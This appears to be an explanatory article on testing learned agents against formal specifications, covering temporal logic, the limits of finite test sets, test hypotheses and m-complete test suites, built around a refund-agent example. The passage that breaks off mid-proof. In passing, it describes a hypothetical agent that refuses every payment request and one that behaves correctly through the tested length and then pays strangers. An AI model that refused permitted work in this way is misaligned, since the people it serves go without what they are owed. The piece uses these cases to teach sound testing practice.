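# Testing learned agents against formal specifications: what finite test sets can guarantee

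## What does it mean for a learned agent to obey a formal specification?

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions in response to observations, using a rule it acquired through training. Examples include game-playing programs, robot controllers and customer-service assistants built on language models. A formal specification describes exactly what behaviour the agent's designers allow, in a notation a computer can check, such as a logical formula or a diagram of states and arrows. The agent obeys the specification if everything it could do, in every situation it could meet, fits that description.

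Testers can try only a few of the situations a learned agent may face. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which proposes a way to choose test cases for agents that learn by trial and error, treats exhaustive testing as infeasible because of the state spaces in which such agents operate. Ordinary software has the same problem, but a programmer can read its code and reason about the untested cases. A learned agent's rule is usually stored in a neural network as thousands to billions of numerical weights, and reading them tells a tester very little about what the agent will do in those cases. Passing a finite set of tests can therefore guarantee something about untried situations only if the tester makes an assumption about the agent and that assumption is true.

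### Policies, environments and traces

An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Its environment is whatever it observes and acts on. Each action changes the environment, and the agent then makes a new observation and uses its policy to choose the next action. A trace is the sequence of observations and actions in one run of this loop. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that errors can compound in this loop. An agent's actions help determine what it sees next, so a small mistake can lead it into situations where it makes larger ones.

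Take an agent that handles refunds for a shop. It receives two inputs: *id*, which means that the customer has passed an identity check, and *ask*, which means that the customer asks for money. It can answer *ok*, *pay* or *refuse*. The shop wants at most one payment per identity check, and it wants verified customers to get their money. A machine with two states, starting in Unverified, captures this completely:

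| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | id | ok | Verified |
| Unverified | ask | refuse | Unverified |
| Verified | id | ok | Verified |
| Verified | ask | pay | Unverified |

Given the inputs *ask, id, ask, ask*, the machine outputs *refuse, ok, pay, refuse*. Its two states record only whether the customer has passed a check since the last payment. A machine of this kind, with an output on every transition, is called a Mealy machine. A learned agent doing the same job need not contain anything that resembles these states. It might be a language model that rereads the whole conversation before every reply. The machine is a reference for the agent's external behaviour.

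### Rules for one step and rules for a whole trace

The simplest specification lists the actions that the agent may take in each state. Marzari and colleagues call the corresponding checks step-wise. In their example, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a given margin of noise. If X is the set of those readings, Y is the set of forbidden outputs and f is the policy, then the policy violates the rule exactly when f(x) is in Y for some x in X.

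This condition does not involve the environment, which makes it comparatively easy to check but limits what the check can establish. A robot that never drives forward at an obstacle may still end up against a wall after a series of permitted turns. "The robot never collides, from any permitted starting point" is a rule about whole traces, and checking it involves the environment as well as the policy.

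The usual language for trace-level rules is linear temporal logic, or LTL. It starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the agent pays", joins them with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and adds operators for time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the standard readings:

- **next p** (X p): p is true at the next step.
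- **eventually p** (F p): p is true now or at some later step.
- **always p** (G p): p is true now and at every later step.
- **p until q** (p U q): q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that.

The operators can be nested, so "always eventually p" means that p happens infinitely often. Manganaris and colleagues use this form for a robot that must keep returning to two offices. The robot must also never enter the conference room when the room is busy.

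The shop's most obvious rule is that no payment may come before an identity check. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of common formulas, has an entry for exactly this shape, "S precedes P". With the shop's events filled in it reads

(not pay) W id

where W is "weak until": either the agent refrains from paying until the check succeeds, or it refrains for ever. The ordinary, strong "until" would also demand that the check succeed at some point. An agent that correctly refused a customer who never passed the check would then count as a violator.

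Even the weak version covers only the first payment. After one *id*, the agent could pay ten times without breaking it. One payment per check takes a further rule:

G (pay implies X ((not pay) W id))

In words: after any payment, no further payment until a new check.

Designers can also write these rules as an automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton, as Manganaris and colleagues note, but some automata have no equivalent formula. For the refund rules, the automaton needs the states Unverified and Verified, plus a rejecting state that it enters when a payment occurs in Unverified and never leaves. The current message, *ask*, is not enough to determine whether *pay* is allowed. Adding the automaton's state to the situation connects the two levels of specification, because it turns the trace rule into a list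 of allowed actions. In Unverified the answer to *ask* must be *refuse*, and in Verified it may be *pay* or *refuse*.

That list is looser than the reference machine. For the inputs *id, ask, ask*, the machine permits only the answers *ok, pay, refuse*. The rule also permits *ok, refuse, pay* and *ok, refuse, refuse*. An agent that refuses every request for money never breaks a rule, but it is useless to the shop. A test against the reference machine detects this fault in two steps (*id, ask*), but no test against the rule can detect it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language-model agents with a measure that does account for such refusals, the "safe success rate", which is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and without a violation. This agent would score zero on customers who are owed a refund.

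### Why "never" is easier to test than "eventually"

An agent that must never make a wrongful payment violates that requirement at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one for which every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can extend into a trace satisfying the property. It defines a liveness property as one for which every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property.

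"A verified customer who asks is eventually paid" is a liveness property. Even after a thousand refusals, a tester cannot fail the agent, because it might pay at the next request. Adding a deadline solves this in practice. "The agent pays by the third request" is a safety property, since the third refusal is an identifiable violation. But someone has to choose the deadline, because the shop's original requirement didn't include one.

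Many rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider give the strong "until" as an example. The rule "(not pay) U id" is equivalent to the safety property "(not pay) W id" together with the liveness property "F id". They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a tester can in principle split any rule and look for violations of the safety part.

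A finite beginning of a trace is bad if every continuation violates the rule, and good if every continuation satisfies it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that every safety property has a bad beginning, unless it allows everything, and that every property of the "eventually" type has a good one, unless it allows nothing. A single *id* confirms "eventually id" for that run, and no finite run refutes it. A finite run can refute "always id" but cannot confirm it. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) considers "p until q" after a series of p's. The property is still undecided at that point, but a q at the next step would satisfy it, and a step with neither p nor q would violate it. No finite observation can confirm or refute "infinitely often p".

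Some agents' runs end when the task is finished or the conversation closes. Dantas and colleagues therefore treat a language-model agent's plan as a finite sequence and use a version of LTL for finite traces. *AgentLTL* (2026), a rule language for agents that call software tools, does the same. On a finished run, "eventually pay" is either true or false, but the verdict depends on where the run stopped, which the tester may have chosen.

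If a deterministic agent can break a safety rule, some finite test exposes it, so the tester never has to watch a run forever. But the tester does not know which of the infinitely many possible tests that is. The refund agent has two inputs, so there are 2ⁿ input sequences of length n, which is more than a million at twenty steps. An agent that behaves correctly for twenty steps and pays a stranger on the twenty-first passes every twenty-step test.

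### Testing, verification and monitoring

In testing, a person or a program chooses inputs, runs the agent on them, and gives each resulting trace to an oracle, the procedure that decides whether the trace passes or fails. For the refund rules, the automaton can serve as the oracle. The test results apply directly only to the runs that took place.

Formal verification aims to prove properties of all possible runs of a system. Its best-known form, model checking, explores every execution of a model of the system and either confirms the specification or returns a violating trace. The result is only as reliable as the model. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) distinguishes white-box systems, whose model accurately reflects the implementation, from black-box systems, which have no reliable model, so an observer must rely on executions alone. A neural network is an odd case because its owner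 has all the weights, from which verification tools can prove some properties directly, while an outside tester may see only the replies.

Run-time monitoring checks a run while it is in progress. A monitor reads the trace step by step and outputs "true", "false" or "?". After it outputs "true" or "false", the verdict never changes. Monitoring needs no model, and its inputs come from actual use. However, it covers only the current run, and an alarm about a payment may come after the money has been sent.

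One of Bollig's examples shows what knowledge of the system can add. A system emits the signal p for a while, then exactly one signal that is either r or e (for "error"), and after that only p forever. The property is that no error ever occurs. When r appears, the monitor can output "true" at once, because the model excludes any later error. Without knowledge of the system, an observer could never reach that verdict, however long the run. The verdict covers the infinite future because it combines a finite observation with a fact about the system, and finite testing can guarantee something about a learned agent only if it is combined with a similar fact.

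### Agents that choose at random

Many policies assign probabilities to the possible actions, and the agent samples one. Language models usually generate text this way. The same test can then pass on one run and fail on another, so a pass describes only a single run, whereas for a deterministic agent in a repeatable setting it describes every run on those inputs. The policy and the environment together determine a probability distribution over traces, and the specification has to constrain that distribution.

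Obedience could mean that no trace with a probability above zero violates the rule. A single failure refutes this, but an agent can't establish it by passing any number of tests. This definition is also stricter than it looks, because networks that choose among a fixed list of actions commonly use a function called softmax, which gives every action some probability above zero, even if only one in a trillion. Under this definition, every such agent violates any rule that forbids an action on the list, unless its builders remove the forbidden actions before the agent samples one.

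Specifications more often limit the probability of a violation. A single failure is then little evidence that the agent breaks the specification, because an agent within the limit may still fail occasionally. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out on 1% of requests from unverified customers, independently each time. The probability that it makes no wrongful payment in a hundred such test requests is about 0.37, and the probability that an unverified customer who asks fifty times gets money is about 0.40. A limit of 1% per request is therefore very different from a limit of 1% per conversation, and the specification has to make clear which one applies.

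A tester can remove the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action. The verdicts are then repeatable, but they apply to a different policy from the one in use, unless the deployed agent also chooses its actions this way.

### When the specification is wrong

If a formal rule is wrong, an agent can pass every test derived from it and still misbehave. Suppose the shop's engineer writes only "(not pay) W id". An agent that pays ten times after a single check will pass every test derived from this formula. The engineer also needed a rule that begins with "always", and mistakes like this are common. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked people to translate English sentences into LTL. In the two student groups whose answers they scored, 47% of the formulas were wrong. Among researchers who had used LTL before, 28% were wrong, though this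 figure rests on only 58 answers. The most common error was a missing "always". When translating formulas into English, half of one class confused strong and weak "until".

Having someone else review the formula is not a reliable way to catch its errors. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people specifications for a team in a simple capture-the-flag game and asked whether each one guaranteed a win. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time. They were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the team to lose, so they tended to approve the specifications that a reviewer needs to catch. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. Most participants had little background in formal methods. Those with such a background did somewhat better but were prone to overconfidence.

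The engineer also can't simply leave writing the specification to a language model. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for most of their survey's main claims as very uncertain, and results like these go out of date quickly, so the figures are better treated as a reason for caution than as an estimate for current systems.

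A correct rule can also mislead if the agent satisfies it trivially. "Every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in any system where nobody sends requests. Armoni, Fix and colleagues (2003), in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, cite the experience of IBM's verification group in Haifa, where typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first checks of a new hardware design, and every such pass pointed to a real problem. Similarly, any agent that never pays unprompted would pass a refund test set that contains no *ask*.

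In both cases, the remedy is to test the specification before testing the agent, by trying it on behaviour it should reject. *SpecRL* (2026) automates a version of this for program specifications by generating deliberately wrong outputs and checking whether the specification excludes them. The shop's engineer could do it by hand with one trace, a single identity check followed by two payments, which the formula "(not pay) W id" wrongly accepts.

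## How do uniformity and regularity assumptions make a finite test set sufficient?

No finite test set can expose every faulty agent, however carefully the tester chooses it. If the longest test has N inputs, an agent that counts its inputs can answer exactly like the reference machine up to the Nth and then pay everyone who asks, much like the refund agent that first pays a stranger on the twenty-first step.

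Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, note that every testing method makes assumptions about the system, whether or not anyone writes them down. A tester who runs the tests t₁ to tₙ and concludes that a property P holds everywhere has assumed at least this:

(P(t₁) and … and P(tₙ)) ⇒ P(x) for every x

An assumption this sweeping is hard to judge directly. *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications* (Bernot, Gaudel and Marre, 1991) proposes building it from smaller assumptions that a person can state and question one at a time. The theory starts with an infinite test set that would show whether a program meets its specification, then adds assumptions until a finite part of that set is enough.

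### The exhaustive test set

Bernot and colleagues worked out the theory for data types, such as lists and stacks, that have an algebraic specification. This is a list of equations, called axioms, that the operations must satisfy. Gaudel and Le Gall's main example is a container of natural numbers, which may hold duplicates and has no order. The expression y::c means the container c with the number y added. The operation isin(x, c) returns true if x is in c and false otherwise, and remove(x, c) takes out one occurrence of x. One of the axioms is

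isin(x, empty) = false

A test of an axiom replaces its variables with specific values, for example isin(0, empty) = false. The program computes both sides and the oracle compares the results. The exhaustive test set contains every such instance of every axiom. It is infinite because there are infinitely many numbers and containers.

A program could pass all of these tests once and still be wrong. If its answers depend on chance or on some hidden internal state, a test that passes today may fail tomorrow. If it can produce containers that no combination of the specified operations produces, no test ever mentions them. And if nobody has a procedure for comparing two results, some tests have no verdict. The testability hypothesis, H_min, is the assumption that the program has none of these problems. Under it, exhaustive testing is decisive:

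H_min(P) ⇒ (P passes every test in the exhaustive set ⇔ P is correct)

For the refund agent, the exhaustive set pairs every finite input sequence with the reference machine's outputs. The agent is testable if it gives the same outputs whenever the tester restarts it and repeats a sequence. The counting agent meets this condition if it restarts its count in each conversation, and some sequence of N + 1 inputs then reveals its fault. If it keeps counting from one conversation to the next, it violates the testability hypothesis, and even the infinite test set proves nothing about it. An agent that samples its actions at random also violates the hypothesis.

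Some specifications have no exhaustive test set. Aiguier, Arnould and colleagues, in *Exhaustive test sets for algebraic specifications*, give an example with three constants and a single axiom, "a = b or a = c", where each test can check only one equation. The test a = b rejects a correct program in which a equals c, and the test a = c rejects a correct program in which a equals b. The only equations that hold in every correct program are trivial ones such as a = a, which faulty programs also satisfy. Allowing a test to check the whole "or" solves the problem. The refund rule also allows alternatives, since the agent may answer a verified customer's *ask* with either *pay* or *refuse*. A tester who specifies one expected answer per test will reject some agents that obey the rule, whereas the automaton accepts both answers.

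### What a usable finite test set needs

Bernot and colleagues never consider a test set on its own. They define a testing context as a set of hypotheses H about the program, a test set T and an oracle, and they call the context practicable if it meets four requirements:

- T is finite.
- The oracle can give a verdict on every test in T.
- Every correct program passes, so the context is "unbiased".
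- Every incorrect program that satisfies H fails, so the context is "valid".

If a program P satisfies the hypotheses H and passes a valid test set T, then P is correct. Any subset of the exhaustive test set is unbiased, because it contains only consequences of the axioms, but validity requires hypotheses. If an incorrect program passes a valid test set, it must have violated at least one of these hypotheses, so the failure does not refute the theory. All the risk therefore lies in H, where a critic can at least see it.

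Four years later, Gaudel explained in *Testing can be formal, too* that a tester who assumes only the testability hypothesis needs the entire exhaustive test set, while one who also assumes the program is correct needs no tests. Practical test sets lie between these extremes, and using fewer tests requires stronger hypotheses.

*Basing test coverage on a formalization of test hypotheses* (Charles and Groz, 1997) proposes reporting these hypotheses as a test set's coverage, instead of the usual percentage of program statements or machine transitions exercised. Readers can then see exactly what they would have to believe to draw conclusions about untested behaviour, which they cannot work out from a figure such as "100% of transitions".

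The oracle may also need hypotheses. A stack is a data type in which a program adds ("pushes") and removes ("pops") items at one end. Bernot and colleagues describe a faulty stack whose "top" operation should return the item at that end, but returns the stack's height instead whenever exactly one push has followed the latest pop. A natural oracle compares two stacks by their heights and by the items that appear as it pops them one by one. Because it never pushes after a pop, it can classify two stacks as equal even though they would behave differently later. Ruling out every such bug would take infinitely many ways of probing the stacks, so the tester has to assume that a few are enough. An outside tester of the refund agent has a similar problem, because only the agent's later answers can reveal whether it is treating a customer as verified.

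### Uniformity and regularity

Two kinds of hypothesis do most of the work. Let Φ(t) be a requirement with the value t in place of its variable. A uniformity hypothesis concerns a class D of values:

for every t₀ in D: P satisfies Φ(t₀) ⇒ P satisfies Φ(t) for every t in D

If the program passes one test from the class, it passes them all, so one is enough. A regularity hypothesis uses a measure of size, |t|, and a limit k:

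(P satisfies Φ(t) for every t with |t| ≤ k) ⇒ P satisfies Φ(t) for every t

Regularity assumes that a program that passes every test up to size k also passes all the larger ones. For the refund agent, this might mean that if it handles every conversation of up to ten messages correctly, it also handles every longer one. A tester might also assume uniformity over the amount of money, so that an agent that refuses a stranger 20 dollars also refuses 30.

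Both hypotheses are implications, so they are weaker than they look. A correct agent satisfies every uniformity and regularity hypothesis, and an agent that fails on every member of a class still satisfies uniformity for that class. Uniformity excludes only agents that pass on some members of the class and fail on others, and regularity excludes only agents whose failures all lie beyond the limit. The agent that pays a stranger on the twenty-first step violates regularity with k = 20 but satisfies it with k = 21, because a test within that limit reveals the failure.

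Charles and Groz restate uniformity for traces: if a system has a trace containing one input from a class, replacing that input with any other from the class gives another of the system's traces. In their example, a system must output x in response to any of the inputs a, b and c, after which the input r resets it. The only test is the sequence b, x, r. Uniformity over a, b and c extends the result to a and c. If the tester also assumes that the reset returns the system to its initial state, the three exchanges can follow one another in any order, any number of times. A single three-step test then covers infinitely many traces, but almost all of that coverage comes from the assumptions.

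The refund agent's input symbols already depend on this kind of uniformity. Real customers write "I'd like my money back" or "where is my refund??", and a tester who records both messages as the symbol *ask* assumes that the wording doesn't affect whether the agent pays. For numerical inputs, a limit on how fast the agent's output can change as the input changes makes the same assumption more precise.

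### Six axioms, six tests

The simplest strategy is to test each axiom once. Gaudel and Le Gall do this for the container, whose full specification has six axioms:

| Axiom | Test | Class the test stands for |
|---|---|---|
| isin(x, empty) = false | isin(0, empty) = false | every number x |
| if x = y: isin(x, y::c) = true | isin(1, 1::2::empty) = true | all equal pairs x, y and every container c |
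| if x ≠ y: isin(x, y::c) = isin(x, c) | isin(1, 0::3::empty) = isin(1, 3::empty) | all unequal pairs x, y and every container c |
| remove(x, empty) = empty | remove(1, empty) = empty | every number x |
| if x = y: remove(x, y::c) = c | remove(0, 0::1::empty) = 1::empty | all equal pairs x, y and every container c |
| if x ≠ y: remove(x, y::c) = y::remove(x, c) | remove(1, 0::empty) = 0::remove(1, empty) | all unequal pairs x, y and every container c |

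Using these classes requires strong assumptions. For example, a faulty isin that looks only at the number added last passes all three isin tests in the table but cannot find the 3 in 0::3::empty. It behaves correctly on some members of the third axiom's class and incorrectly on others, so it violates the uniformity hypothesis for that class.

Gaudel and Le Gall weaken such hypotheses by unfolding, which means replacing a call to an operation with the cases in that operation's own definition. The right-hand side of the third axiom contains the call isin(x, c). By definition, c is either empty, or has x as its latest number, or has some other number there. The class therefore splits into three:

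- **c is empty:** isin(x, y::empty) = false.
- **c is x::c′:** isin(x, y::x::c′) = true.
- **c is y′::c′, with y′ different from x:** isin(x, y::y′::c′) = isin(x, c′).

Each new class needs a test, so the total rises from six to eight. The faulty isin now fails, because the class with x in second place requires a test such as isin(3, 0::3::empty) = true. A version that looks at the latest two numbers may still pass. It fails once the tester unfolds the last of the three classes again, which produces a class with x in third place. Every further round adds two tests and catches a bug one place deeper, but a bug beyond that depth is always possible.

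Unfolding indefinitely leads back to nearly the exhaustive test set. Gaudel and Le Gall report that in practice one or two rounds are enough for what test engineers consider good coverage. This comes from experience with ordinary programs, and no theorem supports it.

The same method works for the refund agent, with the four rows of the reference machine in place of the axioms. Four input sequences cover the rows: *ask*; *id*; *id, id*; and *id, ask*. The last input in each sequence stands for the same input after any history that leaves the customer in the same state. An agent that treats one identity check as valid forever passes all four tests. Unfolding the first row means listing the ways a customer can come to be unverified: the conversation has just begun, the agent has just refused an unverified request, or it has just made a payment. The corresponding tests are *ask*; *ask, ask*;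 and *id, ask, ask*. The agent fails the third because it pays twice. If the tester knew a bound on the number of states inside the agent, they would have a principled point at which to stop unfolding.

### What weaker assumptions cost

The number of tests can grow much faster than it does for the container. Bernot and colleagues consider an operation that checks whether a list of numbers is in order. They use regularity to limit its main axiom to lists of two or three numbers, then split the lists according to whether each number is equal to, less than or greater than the next. This produces three classes of two-number lists and nine of three-number lists. Two simpler axioms need one test each, for a total of 14. Including lists of four numbers would add 27 more tests.

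How the tester divides inputs into classes also matters. If the tester assumed uniformity over all lists of a given length, any list of that length would be an acceptable test. Bernot and colleagues give an example of an unlucky choice, the lists (5, 3) and (4, 2, 6). Because both start with a pair in the wrong order, a program that declares every list of two or more numbers unsorted would pass. An arbitrary choice can also fall outside an axiom's condition, and the test then passes vacuously, as it does when a refund test set contains no *ask*.

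Gaudel reports applying the method to the software of an automatic subway. For the module that controls the doors, 25 axioms led to 254 tests. Of these, 230 concerned the emergency stop, and some combined conditions that the certification process had not yet considered. In the speed control, one axiom set the limit to the lowest of four speeds. Mechanical splitting would have produced 25,920 tests for this axiom alone. Many of the splits were useless, because once one speed is the lowest, the order of the other three should not matter. The testers therefore switched to coarser classes, which required the additional assumption that the order of the higher speeds does not affect what the program computes.

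### Objections to testing by classes

In 1975, Goodenough and Gerhart asked what properties a method of choosing tests must have for a passed test set to imply correctness. They required it to be reliable and valid. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) explains that reliability meant that if one input in a class causes a failure, all of them do, which is the property later called uniformity. Validity meant that for every faulty program, the method allows at least one test set that exposes the fault. Bernot and colleagues regard their own condition, that every incorrect program satisfying H must fail, as similar to Goodenough and Gerhart's.

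Whether a class is reliable depends on the program's faults, which the tester doesn't know. Hamlet and Taylor illustrate the problem with a partition that groups inputs by both the output the specification requires and the output the program gives. Every class is then perfectly uniform, and one test from each would settle whether the program is correct. For the refund agent, one such class would be "conversations in which the agent should refuse but pays". But the tester cannot select an input from that class without already knowing the fault, and never having tested an input from it does not show that it is empty. Showing that it is empty would amount to proving the agent correct without testing. Hamlet and Taylor call such a partition "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". Testers have no assurance that the classes they can actually construct are uniform.

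If uniformity is only approximate, one might still expect a test from every class to be much better than the same number of tests at random. Hamlet and Taylor found that it usually isn't. If a program fails on a fraction θ of inputs, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

With one test in each of K classes, whose failure rates are θ₁ to θ_K, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_K)

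Suppose the inputs are divided into 100 equally likely classes, and all the failures are in one class. If every input in that class fails, testing one input from each class is certain to find a failure, while 100 random tests find one with probability 0.63. This is the most favourable case for classes. If only 1% of the inputs in that class fail, the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.0100 and 0.00995. When Hamlet and Taylor varied an earlier model by Duran and Ntafos, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by classes, and making the classes more uniform changed little. Classes gave a real advantage when they concentrated tests on inputs that were especially likely to fail, which requires some prior idea of where the faults are.

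The gap is larger when the tester wants confidence in a program that has passed. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that passing about 4.6 million random tests, drawn from the situations a program meets in use, gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million runs. Passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that it fails less than about once in 25 runs.

Hamlet and Taylor still call testing by classes an essential part of software development, and they consider classes based on the specification particularly good at revealing cases that a programmer forgot. They also regard testing by classes as the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare for random testing to find. For example, an agent might pay a stranger only after an unusual series of eight messages. Random conversations may never produce that series, but a tester who suspects the fault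 can construct a class for it.

Bernot and colleagues concede that a uniformity hypothesis is strong and may seem unreasonable at first glance, but reply that it makes explicit what testers often assume anyway. This is a fair defence of writing the hypotheses down, but it gives no reason to believe them. Random testing supports a limited claim about how often the program fails in ordinary use, whereas testing by classes supports a claim about every input, but only if the hypotheses are true. The theory provides no estimate of how likely that is.

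An experiment that Gaudel describes gives some indirect evidence. The program was a small procedure from the shutdown system of a nuclear plant, and an earlier project had produced 1,345 mutants of it (copies with deliberately inserted faults). From a specification with 30 axioms, the testers generated five sets of 282 tests, using the same hypotheses each time but making different arbitrary choices within the classes. The sets rejected between 96.5% and 97.8% of the mutants. One would expect such close scores if the classes were nearly uniform, since the choice of representative would then hardly matter. But any surviving mutant that was actually faulty must have violated a hypothesis. The mutants were also variants of a short procedure written by a person, so the result gives little evidence about programs whose rule is spread over millions of learned weights.

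### Size limits and the small-scope hypothesis

To use a regularity assumption, the tester must choose k, and Gaudel and Le Gall warn that this choice often requires knowledge of the code. If a programmer has stored the container in an array with 100 places, the program may pass every test with up to 100 numbers and fail when the 101st is added. A tester who has read the code will set k above 100, but one who has only the specification has no reason to pick that figure. Even with access to a neural network's weights, a tester will seldom find a number among them that corresponds to the array's length.

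Daniel Jackson's small-scope hypothesis is similar to regularity but weaker. It holds that some small input is likely to reveal any given fault, so testing all inputs up to a small size finds a high proportion of faults. Because the hypothesis allows exceptions, passing these tests does not prove correctness even if the hypothesis is true.

Coppit, Yang and colleagues, in *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, tried this on Galileo, a tool that NASA used to estimate the reliability of complex systems. Its inputs are fault trees, diagrams of how failures of parts combine into failure of the whole. The team systematically generated small trees and compared Galileo's answers with those of a simpler, slower program, which served as the oracle. Running about 250,000 trees took a week and revealed eight faults in Galileo, three in the specification, and three in the oracle. One fault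 made Galileo count a system as failed although it still had a working spare part. Earlier tests had missed it because it appeared only when two unusual features occurred together, but a tree with just three basic events was enough to trigger it.

These results support the idea that small inputs reveal many faults, but the method soon reaches its limits. Coppit and colleagues had hoped to cover trees with six events, since they knew of a difficult case of that size, but they only managed to run all the trees with up to five events and no additional constraints. The oracle needed two minutes for a six-event tree, so running all of those would have taken 355 years. The team ended up less confident in Galileo's correctness than they had hoped, and they note that an adversary can always place faults beyond any given limit.

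### Classes that testers revise as they go

The container's classes come from its axioms. Engineers who test a self-driving car have no axioms for what a camera sees, so they rely on expert judgement. They might assume that a system for detecting the vehicle ahead will behave the same way on all sunny, straight roads. Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, treat such classes as provisional. Experts choose categories, such as time of day (day or night) and vehicle ahead (present or absent), and inputs with the same value in every category form a class. The system "demonstrates believed equivalence" on a test set if all tests in the same class receive the same evaluation, such as "detected correctly".

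This describes only the tests run so far, and the next one may contradict it. Suppose the system misses a white truck in heavy snow, although it has detected every other vehicle in the same class. The engineers may decide that the system is at fault and repair it, or that the class was too coarse and refine it. They can refine it by splitting an existing value in two (white vehicles and others) or by adding a category (snow or no snow). Adding a category always restores agreement, because the engineers can define it so that the contradicting test is alone on one side, but such a refinement doesn't predict anything about other inputs. Cheng and Yan therefore suggest additional conditions for neural networks, such as a minimum distance between the new boundary and the existing tests, or a region around the new test in which the evaluation stays the same.

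Refinement also makes it harder to have a test in every class. With 50 categories of two values each, there are 2⁵⁰ classes, more than a thousand trillion. Cheng and Yan instead cover every combination of values for each pair of categories, which takes at most 4,900 tests in this case. Almost all classes then contain no test, so the tester has to assume not only uniformity within classes but also that no fault depends on three or more categories at once.

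Cheng and Yan applied the method to two small neural networks, one that keeps a car in its lane and one that controls its speed. Each input started as a single interval. The program sorted outputs into five types, from "strong left" to "strong right" for steering, and cut an interval whenever two tests in the same class produced different types. The cuts show how finely a tester must divide the inputs before the network's behaviour within each class looks uniform. They don't indicate failures, because a good controller also has to steer differently in different situations. For the lane-keeping network, the range of sideways speed was cut into 28 intervals after the first 1,000 tests and 41 after 80,000. New cuts had become rare by then, but this is weak evidence that the classes were nearly right, because the intervals for the six inputs together defined about 11.7 million classes, and more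 than 99% of them contained no test.

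## When does a finite test suite prove a finite-state system correct?

If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states in the agent, they know how far to unfold the refund machine's cases and can compute a finite list of input sequences to test. Any agent within that limit that passes all of these tests agrees with the refund machine on every input sequence, however long.

Here, two histories put the agent in the same state if it would respond identically to everything that could follow, regardless of how it works inside. Even a language model that rereads the whole conversation has only two states if its answers depend only on whether the customer has passed a check since the last payment.

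### Fault domains

A fault domain is a set of machines that the tester assumes includes the real system. A test suite is complete for a fault domain if every correct machine passes it and every faulty machine in the domain fails at least one test. A faulty machine outside the domain may pass every test. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) describe the difficulty as choosing a domain that contains the faults real systems have but allows a suite small enough to run.

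The most studied domain contains all machines with at most m states, and a suite that is complete for it is called m-complete. If the reference machine has n states, the tester allows for k = m − n extra states. The bound m serves the same purpose as the regularity hypothesis, but the tester no longer has to guess a limit on test size, because the length of the longest test follows from m.

The theory also assumes that the agent responds to every input in every state and that the testability hypothesis holds, including a reliable reset before each test. The reference machine must have no two equivalent states, which the tester can always ensure by merging any that are equivalent.

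### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently published the standard way to build an m-complete suite, now known as the W-method. It has three ingredients:

- **A state cover A.** This is a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the reference machine. It includes the empty sequence, which reaches the initial state.
- **A distinguishing set W.** For any two states of the reference machine, W contains at least one input sequence to which they respond differently.
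- **The number k of extra states.**

If I is the set of inputs, the suite is

A · I^(≤k+1) · W

where I^(≤k+1) contains every sequence of at most k + 1 inputs, including the empty one, and the dots mean "followed by". Each test goes to a known state, takes up to k + 1 arbitrary steps, and then tries to identify where it has arrived.

For the refund machine, A = {empty, *id*}, because the agent starts in Unverified and *id* takes it to Verified. One input is enough for W. The answer to *ask* is *refuse* in Unverified and *pay* in Verified, so W = {*ask*}. With k = 0, the formula gives five different sequences, but two of them are beginnings of others and need no separate run. Three tests remain:

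| Test | Expected answers | What the last answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| ask, ask | refuse, refuse | A refusal leaves the customer unverified |
| id, id, ask | ok, ok, pay | A repeated check leaves the customer verified |
| id, ask, ask | ok, pay, refuse | A payment uses up the check |

The last test begins with *id, ask*, so it also confirms the machine's remaining transition, in which *id* leads from Unverified to Verified. If the agent has at most two states, passing these three short tests proves it correct on all conversations.

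Allowing for extra states makes the suite longer. The tests that remain after the removal of beginnings are of two kinds. There are 2^(k+1) sequences of k + 3 inputs that start with *id* and end with *ask*, and 2^k sequences of k + 2 inputs that both start and end with *ask*. The total is 3 · 2^k:

| Extra states k | Most states covered | Tests | Inputs in the longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
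| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 96 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 3,072 | 13 |
| 20 | 22 | 3,145,728 | 23 |

### Why passing the suite is enough

*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) divides the proof into two steps, which can be illustrated with the refund agent.

The first step is to show that the suite reaches every state of the agent. A passing agent answers *ask* with *refuse* at the start and with *pay* after *id*, so the empty history and *id* must lead to different states. The agent has at most k other states. Suppose the tester extends these two histories one input at a time, in every possible way. Each round reaches at least one new state unless there are none left to reach, so k rounds are enough to reach them all. The sequences in A · I^(≤k) therefore visit every state of the agent, although the tester does not know which sequence visits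 which state.

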